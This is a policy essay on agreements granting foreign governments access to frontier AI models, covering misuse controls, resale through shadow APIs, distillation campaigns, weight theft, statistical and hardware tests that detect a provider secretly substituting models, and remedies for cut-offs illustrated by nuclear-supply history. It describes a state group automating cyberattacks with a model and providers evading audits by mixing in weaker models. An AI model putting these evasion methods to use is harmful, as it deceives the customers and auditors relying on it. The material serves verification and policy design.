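A provider will usually ask for the identity of everyone who uses the model, a log of their requests, and a limit on how much each person may use. With these it can trace an attack to one account and close that account without cutting off a whole country. Recipients should want identity checks too, since everyone lost access to Fable 5 in June because there were none.

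The public evidence of misuse mostly concerns users whom the provider had not vetted. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and software the group built around it. No comparable public case seems to involve an organisation that a provider had vetted for gated access, although a provider would have little reason to publicise one.

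Logging is the hardest of these conditions for a government to accept. A tax ministry's requests contain citizens' data, and a defence ministry's requests may reveal which of its systems have security flaws. If an American company holds the logs, American courts can order it to hand them over. An agency that both parties accept could instead keep the logs in the recipient's country for, say, 90 days. The provider's automated filters would still screen each request as it arrives. If a filter flags a request, the provider could ask the agency for that account's log and suspend the account if the agency refused.

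A provider can also easily use misuse as an excuse to withhold access, because defensive security work looks like an attack. An engineer who asks a model to break into a copy of her own company's network sends much the same request as a criminal would. RUSI adds that some security researchers are unsure what their access allows them to do. An agreement on a cyber model should therefore list the permitted work in advance, and a provider that alleges misuse should have to name the account involved and the rule broken.

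### Diversion to third countries

An approved recipient can pass its access on to people the provider has refused. The usual condition forbids recipients from reselling access or sharing API keys, the passwords software uses to reach a model.

There is a market for resold access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not. The services appeared in the code behind 187 research papers, most of whose authors worked in countries such as China. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17. Eleven rely on open-source software that pools keys and spreads requests across them, so one account can have many hidden customers.

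US officials and developers describe the same trade. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI, in a February letter to a House committee, described Chinese companies using "third-party routers" and networks of unauthorised resellers. None of this evidence shows how often the resellers get their keys from a vetted foreign government or utility, which a drafter would most like to know.

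A badly worded ban on resale would prohibit ordinary outsourcing. Hospitals buy software from contractors, and contractors use subcontractors, so a provider that wanted to escape its obligation could probably find an unapproved company among them. A safer agreement would define resale as giving access to anyone outside an agreed register, let the recipient add contractors within a few days, and give the recipient a short period to remove an unapproved user before the provider may suspend anyone else. The provider could also tie each access key to the recipient's network, which would make a stolen or borrowed key much less useful.

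### Distillation

Distillation lets a recipient copy some of a frontier model's abilities without access to its weights. Providers therefore forbid customers from training competing models on outputs, limit the number of requests, and look for suspicious patterns.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Many of the accounts may therefore have looked no busier than an office worker's, and a limit on each account would have done little. Anthropic identified the campaigns by linking accounts through their internet addresses and other technical data.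 Its head of threat intelligence told Fox News there was no immediate "silver bullet".

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, goes further. It names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The three US security agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the best evidence is in the American companies' records.

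One problem with the agencies' advice is that the warning signs also fit an honest recipient fairly well. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and coordinated behaviour across many accounts. A national health service that built a model into its emergency call software could show all of these in its first week. The recipient should therefore file a forecast of its use with the provider, and the provider should have to compare any alarm with that forecast before acting on the alarm.

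The second problem is more serious. The agencies suggest that providers route suspected distillers to less capable models without telling them, limit the depth of the model's reasoning, or vary its answers. If the provider's filter wrongly flags a hospital, the hospital gets worse answers without knowing it. An access agreement should forbid secret downgrades of registered recipients but let the provider block them openly. The provider will object that a distiller could learn from a warning which behaviour triggered the filter. It could avoid this by warning the agency that keeps the logs rather than the individual user.

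Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. A recipient can promise not to sell its logs, but even perfect monitoring would not let the provider detect a sale.

A ban on distillation can also restrict more than is needed to protect the provider. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A country might want to distill a smaller model for its own languages or for clinics with poor internet connections. If the ban covers any model that competes with the provider's, a country could also breach it by joining a multinational project like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose. The parties could allow distillation for named tasks and below a stated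 model size, and limit the ban to general-purpose models.

### Theft of weights held abroad

A thief who copies the weights from a foreign data centre gets the model itself, not just the imitation that distillation produces. The provider will therefore set a security standard for the building, the staff and the software. A drafter could refer to the five-level security scale that the American research organisation RAND published in 2024. A site at the first level should stop amateurs, and one at the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

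One of the more useful measures limits how fast data can leave the site. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the site sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. The site then needs an outgoing connection of only about four megabytes a second. A thief using the whole connection would need nearly three days to send out the weights, and customers would notice at once. A thief using 1% of it to avoid attention would need more than nine months. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the site also has to search people and equipment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar control in the START I nuclear treaty, under which inspectors stayed at certain facilities day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item.

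There is little public evidence of this risk. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. Like an access agreement, that case involved a trusted customer, but it did not involve a current frontier model or a spy.

Security standards are perhaps the easiest condition for a provider to use as a way of refusing access. No standard gives much protection against the host government, which controls the police, the power supply and the staff's visas, so a provider can always say that the risk remains. It can also demand stricter security than its own sites have. The recipient should ask for the standard that the provider applies to the same model at home, and for a jointly chosen auditor to certify the site. If the provider still worries about the host government, it could start by sharing an older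 model and move to the current one after a year without a breach.

### Testing which model answers

The recipient sees only text, which may come from a smaller model or from a quantised copy of the promised one. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer digits and is cheaper to run. Most current tests for such substitutions build on, or are alternatives to, the method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024).

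The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service being checked, then compares the answers. In the main experiment, the prompts were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. The model had to continue each extract for up to 50 tokens, and the test used an average of ten continuations per prompt from each source. A model chooses its words partly at random, so even two copies of the same model will give different answers. The tester therefore checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

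A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy measures the difference. The tester scores two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Let *T* be the average score for two trusted answers, *S* the average for two answers from the service, and *X* the average for one answer of each kind. Then

discrepancy = *T* + *S* − 2*X*.

If both services run the same model, answers from different services resemble each other as much as answers from the same service do. All three averages might then be around 12, and the discrepancy would be close to zero. If *T* and *S* are 12 but *X* is only 10, the discrepancy is 4. To find out whether chance could produce a 4, the tester can shuffle the answers into two random piles a thousand times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the tester concludes that the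 services differ.

In simulations, the test detected quantisation and similar changes with a median success rate of 77%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests. Nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models through these endpoints in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 of the 31 differed from the weights Meta published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output.

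The discrepancy was only moderately related to how well the endpoints did at programming tasks, so a failed test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is worse. Some discrepancies were large, though. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### What later tests can detect

A provider can cheat by mixing answers from different models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy, the discrepancy test did no better than chance. Classifiers that try to recognise a model's style could not distinguish quantised models from the originals, and their scores on standard benchmarks were nearly the same. For one large Llama model, the scores on a general knowledge test were 78.2% and 77.8%. Asking the model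 its name does not help, because a hidden instruction can tell it what to reply. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no method based on software alone was reliable against a determined provider.

Swapped answers are also harder to detect because honest providers use different randomness settings, hidden instructions and repetition penalties, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the older tests so that they would not flag providers for these differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted tests had no power to detect a service that swapped a tenth of its answers.

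The paper's own test measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model, corrects for differences that affect all the answers alike, and counts the answers that still look odd. It caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it almost never caught a provider mixing in the same model's previous release, even when that release produced a quarter of the answers. That substitution is the greatest risk for an access agreement, because a developer always has its previous release available. The test also requires the promised model's weights, which the recipient of a closed model doesn't have.

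Two other methods work without access to the weights. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, asking a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts. Models pick some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. In trials on 16 models, including recent versions of Claude and GPT, an audit of 250 requests could usually detect a complete swap. It cost less than five cents for the four models whose costs were calculated. However, the correct model could also fail the audit if its instructions had been changed, and a provider could easily recognise five fixed prompts.

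Buyers on the grey market fare worse than these subtle cases suggest. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 endpoints from three shadow APIs, which resell model access, and found that 11 did not match the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. These resellers have no reputation to protect, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier developer would treat a foreign government.

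### Comparing the export with the home service

For a closed model, the natural baseline for the recipient's service is the service that customers get in the provider's home state. If the agreement contains a parity clause, comparing the two directly tests whether the provider is complying with it. The comparison needs a trusted tester in both places and could work as follows.

1. One tester uses an ordinary customer's account in the home state, and another uses one of the recipient's accounts.
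2. Both send the same prompts at the same hours with the same settings, mixed in with ordinary work so that the provider cannot pick them out.
3. The home tester repeats the exercise from a second home account. The difference between the two home accounts shows how much honest service varies.
4. The testers report a problem only if the exported service differs from the home service by clearly more than the two home accounts differ from each other.
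5. They keep the prompts secret and replace them regularly.

The third step deals with much of the honest variation that *API-TAIL* describes, without access to the weights. It can't deal with all of it, because a provider may have declared, lawful reasons to run different safeguards abroad. The provider should have to list these differences in advance.

Finding the home tester will take some negotiation. The Commerce Department's testing body has the skills, but the department cut off foreigners' access in June, so a recipient may prefer a private auditor. For a gated model, the home tester must also be one of a few approved organisations, and the provider will know who they are. If the law restricts sending the model's answers abroad, the foreign tester can send the answers it collected to the home tester and get back only the result.

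Slower or more restricted service is easier to detect. The testers can time the replies, count the errors and compare how often each service refuses the same harmless requests. An automatic monitor can then watch for changes between full tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that looks for prompts on which a model is nearly undecided between two answers, since a small change to the model can change which answer it gives. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can vary even while the provider considers it the same model. An agreement that promises only a named model does not cover that case, so the recipient also needs a promised level of performance.

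### How many tasks a fair test needs

Performance tests need more data than most people expect. Suppose the home service completes 70% of a set of tasks and the recipient suspects that its own service completes only 65%. The number of tasks needed on each side is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of accusing an honest provider to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.70 and 0.65, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,400 tasks on each side.

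| Success rate at home | Success rate abroad | Tasks needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | about 350 |
| 70% | 65% | about 1,400 |
| 70% | 68% | about 8,400 |
| 70% | 69% | about 33,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many test tasks. A few dozen tasks would be enough to detect the shadow APIs' worse medical answers, but a provider that lowered its model's performance by two points would be hard to catch. The 5-point gap could come from sending a quarter of requests to a model that completes only half the tasks.

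Giving both services the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because most are easy or hard for both, and only tasks where one service succeeds and the other fails show a difference. If the home service alone succeeds on 10% of tasks and the exported service alone on 5%, about 470 shared tasks are enough to detect the same 5-point gap.

Repeated testing creates false alarms. With a 5% error rate, an honest provider that is tested every month has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. If each failure leads to a second test with fresh tasks, and only failing both counts, that chance falls to about 3%. However, a provider with a real 5-point gap would fail both tests only 64% of the time in any one month. This tradeoff seems reasonable, since a persistent shortfall will probably show up within a few months and a wrongly accused provider may stop cooperating.

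### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that provides evidence text alone cannot. The manufacturer installs a secret key in the processor. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads, which can include the model's weights, and signs the fingerprint with the key. The recipient checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If the recipient's encrypted connection ends inside the protected part of the machine, the provider cannot pass this check with one server and then route the recipient's requests to another.

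Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one chip. Output fell by 15% when the chip was handling only one request, but by less than 3% when it was handling 64 at once, a loss that a busy provider could tolerate. Cryptographic proofs, which would not require anyone to trust the chip, are far from practical. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

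Attestation has several limits in an access agreement:

- The provider has to agree to it, and to run the exported service on chips that support it.
- A fingerprint shows that a file is the same as before, but somebody has to confirm that the file is the promised model. For a closed model, that means an auditor who sees the weights at the provider's site and records the fingerprint of each release.
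- The recipient has to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia is an American company, so a recipient that worries about Washington has only moved its trust from one American company to another.
- Physical access weakens the guarantee. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A provider that runs its own data centre has all the physical access it wants.

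When the weights are in the recipient's country, attestation also protects the provider, which can encrypt the weights so that only an attested machine can read them. However, the recipient's side then has physical access to the machines and could tamper with them to defeat attestation. Attestation is still worth having wherever the weights are held, because a provider would have to tamper with its own machines to defeat it, which is much harder to explain afterwards than a routing error.

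An auditor at the provider's site could also rerun a sample of requests. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes statistical comparisons from checks that use a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the seed and the weights, the auditor can regenerate an answer and see how closely it matches the one the recipient received. The auditor should not require an exact match, because differences in chips and software also affect answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the randomness, these differences meant that answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model across 100 prompts.

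### A better model kept back

These tests compare the exported service with something the tester can reach, so they can't reveal a stronger model that the provider uses only internally or secretly supplies to an agency of its home government. The exported model could pass every parity test and attestation and still be a year behind that stronger model.

Arms control has the same difficulty with undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, after which international inspectors confirmed violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and it took defectors to reveal the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. The United States rejected a proposed verification method for that convention because it might expose proprietary information. AI developers will raise the same objection, with more reason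 than most, because a list of their unreleased models would be valuable to competitors. Inspections can also stop for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

If the provider has promised to disclose long-held internal models in confidence, a senior officer could sign a statement every three months that the disclosure is complete. The agreement could protect employees who tell the auditor that the statement is false, which would give the recipient a lawful way to learn what a defector might reveal. The auditor who certifies the provider's monthly chip use can also help detect undisclosed models, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. If the records show a large run that ended five months ago and no release has followed, the auditor can ask what became of the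 model. This check would not catch a model that the provider had improved with a modest amount of further training.

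## Enforcing the obligation when the provider stops

An auditor can show that a provider has cut off a recipient or sent it a weaker model, but the recipient still needs a remedy. A remedy may restore access, compensate the recipient for its loss, or discourage cut-offs. Courts mostly award money, and they struggle to do even that against the provider's home state.

### Why courts come too late

Suppose the United States orders a developer to stop serving Norwegian hospitals, in breach of an agreement with Norway. If the hospitals sue the US government in Oslo, they face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another country's acts of government. If they sue in Washington, they need a right that American law recognises, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review. Norway could go to arbitration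 only if the US had agreed to that in advance, and the US would probably invoke a security exception.

Immunity also protects most government property from seizure, so a claimant can win and still not collect. The claimant usually has to find property that the state uses for business. In 1984, for example, France's Court of Cassation let creditors pursue money that Iran had assigned to the commercial activity behind their claim.

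That dispute also shows how slowly such cases move. Iran stopped paying for two French reactors in 1979. The builder, Framatome, relied on an arbitral award of July 1985 when it tried to freeze loan repayments due to Iran, and that attempt was still before the judges in Court of Cassation (France)'s *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome* (1990). In October 1991, twelve years after the cancellation, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other companies about $716 million, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991).

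A hospital that needs a model to defend its network cannot wait for money the way a reactor builder can. The harm also grows as backlogs build up and rivals with the model pull ahead. If developers release a new model every four months, four will come out during an 18-month arbitration, and an order to restore the original model would be worth little. Even the fast-moving AstraZeneca case took about two months to produce a first order.

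Freezing money is often the most useful thing a court can do quickly while arbitrators consider the rest of the dispute. Such a freeze was at issue in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1989). It helps only if there is money within the court's reach.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Governments have broken promises of access to a dangerous technology before. On 19 August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on building an atomic bomb together. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes its terms. Scientists in the two countries would have "full and effective interchange" of research, but sharing the design of large plants depended on further arrangements. The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the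 war. Neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent.

In September 1944 the two leaders added that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. Their successors and Canada's prime minister signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When Britain then asked for help with plutonium reactors, Harry Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it.

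Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended nuclear cooperation with other countries from 1 January 1947, according to the UK Defence Journal. The wartime promises were secret, so they could not restrain the legislators, few of whom knew that the act broke them. Some American officials doubted that the 1944 document was genuine even after London sent a photocopy.

Britain did have some leverage. From July 1946 the two countries split new uranium ore equally, and British stocks grew while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, largely to get more of the ore. Under the deal of January 1948 it took most of the supply, while Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, because of the 1946 act. Britain had traded ore that the United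 States needed at once for information that would arrive later, if at all. It might have done better to release the ore in instalments as the information arrived.

Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. On 3 July 1958, Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defense Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear weapons information (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*). Britain regained access after eleven and a half years, once it could build the weapons itself and had knowledge to trade. A country that abandons its own AI project in exchange for access gives up this means of regaining access if the provider stops.

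### Fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium that two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, would need for 30 years (IAEA, *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*, 1971). In return, India agreed to use no other fuel there, which ruled out a second supplier. It also agreed to hold no more than one full load plus whatever both governments thought necessary for continuous operation, which prevented it from building up a large reserve.

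After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the United States created a group of supplier countries to restrict nuclear trade, and a few years later it halted its own exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). In 1978, Congress required countries buying American nuclear fuel after September 1980 to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, arguing that the new law could not change its 1963 agreement with the United States.

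In Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a record of India's lower house, the Indian foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said that President Carter had overruled the American nuclear regulator in June 1980 and approved two overdue fuel shipments to India. By April 1981, he said, only one had arrived. When India asked for assurances of future supply, the US government replied formally that the agreement made them unnecessary, but hinted informally that more fuel would be hard to get. It then suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement.

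India had a counter-threat. Warren Christopher, the US deputy secretary of state, had told Congress that India would probably consider itself free of its own obligations if shipments stopped. It might then extract plutonium from the American fuel it already held. Both governments therefore had a reason to preserve some version of the agreement.

In July 1982 Washington proposed that France supply the fuel on the 1963 terms. By October, however, France wanted safeguards to continue after 1993, and India refused, Rao told the upper house (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). A member of parliament said the station was meanwhile running at 40 to 50% of capacity. France and India settled their differences late that year, and French fuel kept Tarapur running until the agreement expired.

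The 1963 promise did not restore American deliveries, but it did get India a substitute on nearly the original terms. An AI agreement could name a substitute provider from the start and include the home state's consent. But the nearest equivalent to an American frontier model is usually another American model, and the same government order can stop access to both.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

In 1974 the shah of Iran lent $1 billion to France's atomic energy commission to build Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Iran also held 40% of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif, according to a 1977 report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. That stake amounts to a tenth of the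 plant.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the arrangement and stopped paying. It demanded its loan back with interest, while French companies claimed compensation for cancelled orders. A deal in late 1986 included a partial repayment of $330 million, and the Iranian parliament approved arbitration of the rest in May 1987 (MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987)). French officials hoped a settlement would also lead Iran to help free hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

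By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reports that a last-minute request for it stopped the signing of a settlement that July. The parties settled at the end of the year, and Iran got back a total of $1.6 billion. American prices were by then more than two and a half times their 1974 level, so the money bought less than the original loan would have in 1974. France refused to deliver any fuel, arguing that the contract had expired in 1990.

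Iran withdrew first, so the case is weak evidence that an investor that kept its commitments would be treated as badly. But it does show that owning a tenth of a plant does not guarantee being able to use it. Eurodif's plant was in France and operated under French law alone, whereas its rival Urenco operates under a treaty between Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. A government that helps pay for an AI data centre abroad should expect to have a claim to its money if the arrangement fails, but should not count on getting the computing power.

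### When stopping pays

A provider or home state tempted to stop providing access will weigh what it would gain against how the recipient could respond. A simple repeated game, with invented figures, shows what changes the outcome of that comparison.

Suppose honouring the deal is worth 10 per period to the provider's side, meaning the developer and the home state together. They value a benefit in the next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, a number called the discount factor. If a cut-off drives the recipient away for good, they lose 9 in the next period, 8.1 in the one after, and so on:

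10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90.

A one-off gain of less than 90 therefore does not justify a cut-off. But a recipient whose hospitals and tax office run on the model may protest and then return after two periods because it has no alternative. In that case, the provider's side loses only 9 + 8.1, or about 17, so a gain of 40 is well worth taking. Dependence makes a cut-off more harmful to the recipient while reducing the loss to the provider's side.

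The recipient can raise the price again with a bond, a sum that the provider's side deposits and forfeits if it stops.

| What follows the cut-off | Cost to the provider's side | Is a gain of 40 worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient leaves for good | 90 | No |
| The recipient returns after two periods | 17.1 | Yes |
| It returns after two periods and collects a bond of 25 | 42.1 | No |
| The same, but the bond has only an even chance of paying out | 29.6 | Yes |
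| A fallback model lets the recipient stay away for six periods | 42.2 | No |
| Six such recipients all stay away for two periods | 102.6 | No |

The fourth row shows why a bond should pay out almost automatically. The last row suggests that dependent countries can protect one another if each would cut its purchases when any of them lost access, though each would be tempted to leave the cuts to the others.

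These figures are for a patient provider. A government facing an election might value the next period half as much as this one, and losing the recipient for good would then mean a loss of 10 instead of 90.

They also treat the developer and its government as one party. If 8 of the 10 goes to the developer and 2 to the government, the government loses only 18 when the recipient leaves permanently. It would take the gain of 40 even if the recipient were completely independent. June 2026 looked similar, since the Commerce Department made the decision and Anthropic lost the sales. A bond posted by the developer would have punished the party that wanted to continue. To deter a home state, the bond has to be the state's own money, or the recipient has to be able to withhold something the state values.

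### Escrow and daily penalties

Money in escrow sits with a neutral bank, which pays it out when an agreed event occurs. The event should be quick to verify, such as an auditor certifying that the service has fallen below 80% of the promised volume for three days. If payment depends on who was at fault, the recipient has to return to arbitration to get paid. Banks already pay standby letters of credit by checking the documents and leaving the parties to argue afterwards. The bank should be outside the home state, and the currency should be one whose transfers the home state cannot block.

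A recipient can also pay its own fees into an escrow account that releases them to the provider each month as service is delivered, so the recipient never pays for access it did not get. Iran did the reverse by lending money to the supplier's state, and the French companies then tried to freeze the repayments.

A daily penalty sets how much the recipient is due. It should rise over time because the harm grows. The Supreme Court held in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) that English courts will not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects, so the parties should record how they estimated the loss. They must also state that the penalty is due even if a government order caused the stoppage, because such an order would otherwise usually excuse the developer.

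The developer will charge for taking on that risk. If both sides expect one 20-day cut-off every five years and the penalty is $1 million a day, the expected cost is $4 million a year, and the price of access will probably rise by at least that much. The recipient is in effect buying insurance from the developer, and it might get better terms from an insurer. An export insurance company covered part of the French firms' losses on Eurodif.

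### Suspending what the recipient supplies

Some recipients supply things the provider's side needs. Brookings points out that American AI depends on chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. International law lets a state that suffers a breach suspend some of its own obligations in return, if the response is proportionate and, where possible, reversible.

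A recipient can restore access by withholding something the provider's country needs. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, as part of a truce in which China agreed to export more of the rare-earth minerals that American factories were short of. But few recipients control anything that scarce.

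How soon withholding supplies has an effect also depends on the product. Withholding new lithography machines would take many months to hurt, because chipmakers already have machines, while withholding spare parts and maintenance would hurt sooner. Withholding data-centre capacity would take effect the same day, but it would hit the developer first, even though the home state may have ordered the developer to stop providing access.

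Brookings argues that middle powers should not use these positions as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. It lists likely American responses, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips that remain exposed to US jurisdiction. An open-ended exchange of suspensions would probably hurt Japan more than the United States.

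A narrower version seems safer. The agreement could require the recipient to make priority deliveries of a named product only in months when it receives its promised access. Both governments would then know the consequence of a cut-off in advance, and neither would have to improvise a retaliation.

### A copy held in escrow

Hosting the weights in the recipient's country does little to protect access if the provider still controls them, because its home state can order it to switch them off. Under weight escrow, an independent holder would keep a locked copy of the weights and release it if supply stops. Software customers have long used similar arrangements in case a supplier goes bankrupt.

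1. With each new release, the provider places the encrypted weights in a data centre in the recipient's country, together with the software and safety filters needed to run them.
2. It divides the key among three holders in different countries, so that any two can unlock the copy and none can do so alone.
3. An auditor tests each deposit to confirm that it is the current model and that it works.
4. If supply fails for three days, and an agreed panel has not found the recipient at fault, two holders unlock the copy. It runs only on machines that have passed hardware attestation and keep the weights hidden from their users.
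5. The machines lock the copy again when normal supply resumes.

Depositing the weights abroad is the only remedy here that restores the same model without the home state reversing its decision. The home state has to consent beforehand, however, because the deposit is itself an export that it can forbid. It can also threaten any key holder within its reach. No frontier developer appears to have accepted such terms, and a government would be least likely to allow them for a model like Mythos 5. A thief who obtained two parts of the key could run the model indefinitely, and the provider could not repair a flaw in its safeguards.

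An escrowed copy also loses most of its value at about the time freely available models catch up with it. If they are six months behind, the copy would have covered June's 19-day cut-off with almost no loss but would be worth little half a year later. The recipient also needs chips to run the copy. It could use them for its own research in normal times and free them up in an emergency.

### A weaker model of one's own

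The recipient can keep a fallback model without anyone's permission, by downloading an open-weight model or contracting with an allied developer. If the provider stops, service can then resume at a lower level. As the game showed, a fallback also deters cut-offs.

A fallback has to be kept in working order, so storing a copy on a disk is not enough. Ministries could run part of their work on it one day a month and record what fails. Leicht warns of the opposite mistake, in which a government that has paid for a national developer forces everyone to use that developer's weaker product. He describes French civil servants who begin meetings by struggling with a domestically made video tool and then switch to a phone call. The fallback should get limited support, and no rule should push companies to use it while the imported service is working.

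| Remedy | Restores access? | Compensates? | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | No | Yes, up to the deposit | The home state only if it put up the money |
| Daily penalty | No | Yes, at a higher price for access | Mainly the developer |
| Matching suspension | Only if the home state gives way | No | Yes, if the recipient supplies something scarce |
| Weights hosted under the provider's control | No | No | Very little |
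| Weights in escrow | Yes, at the level of the last deposit | No | Yes, because a cut-off achieves less |
| Fallback model | Partly | No | Yes, because the recipient can stay away longer |

### The nuclear fuel bank

Countries that buy reactor fuel abroad share a form of insurance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, typically enough for one full load of a large reactor or three partial reloads (IAEA). Donors, including the United States, the EU and a private foundation, gave $150 million, which should cover 20 years of operation, according to NucNet.

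A country can ask for this fuel if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot buy elsewhere. The IAEA's director general decides whether the request meets criteria that the agency's board has already approved (IAEA). The fuel's supplier has no say in the decision. Arms Control Today (2015) explains that the agency always considered this essential, because a reserve that needed the supplier state's consent would offer no credible assurance. Weight escrow likewise needs a release process that does not depend on the supplier's consent.

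Nobody has requested uranium from the bank since it opened in December 2019, according to the plant that stores it (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). This may be because the reserve discourages cut-offs or because the commercial market has worked, and the record doesn't show which. The bank also excludes some of the countries most likely to need it, since a recipient must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency and be complying with it (IAEA). India would not have qualified in 1980 because it refused to open all its facilities to inspection, which is also why it lost American fuel.

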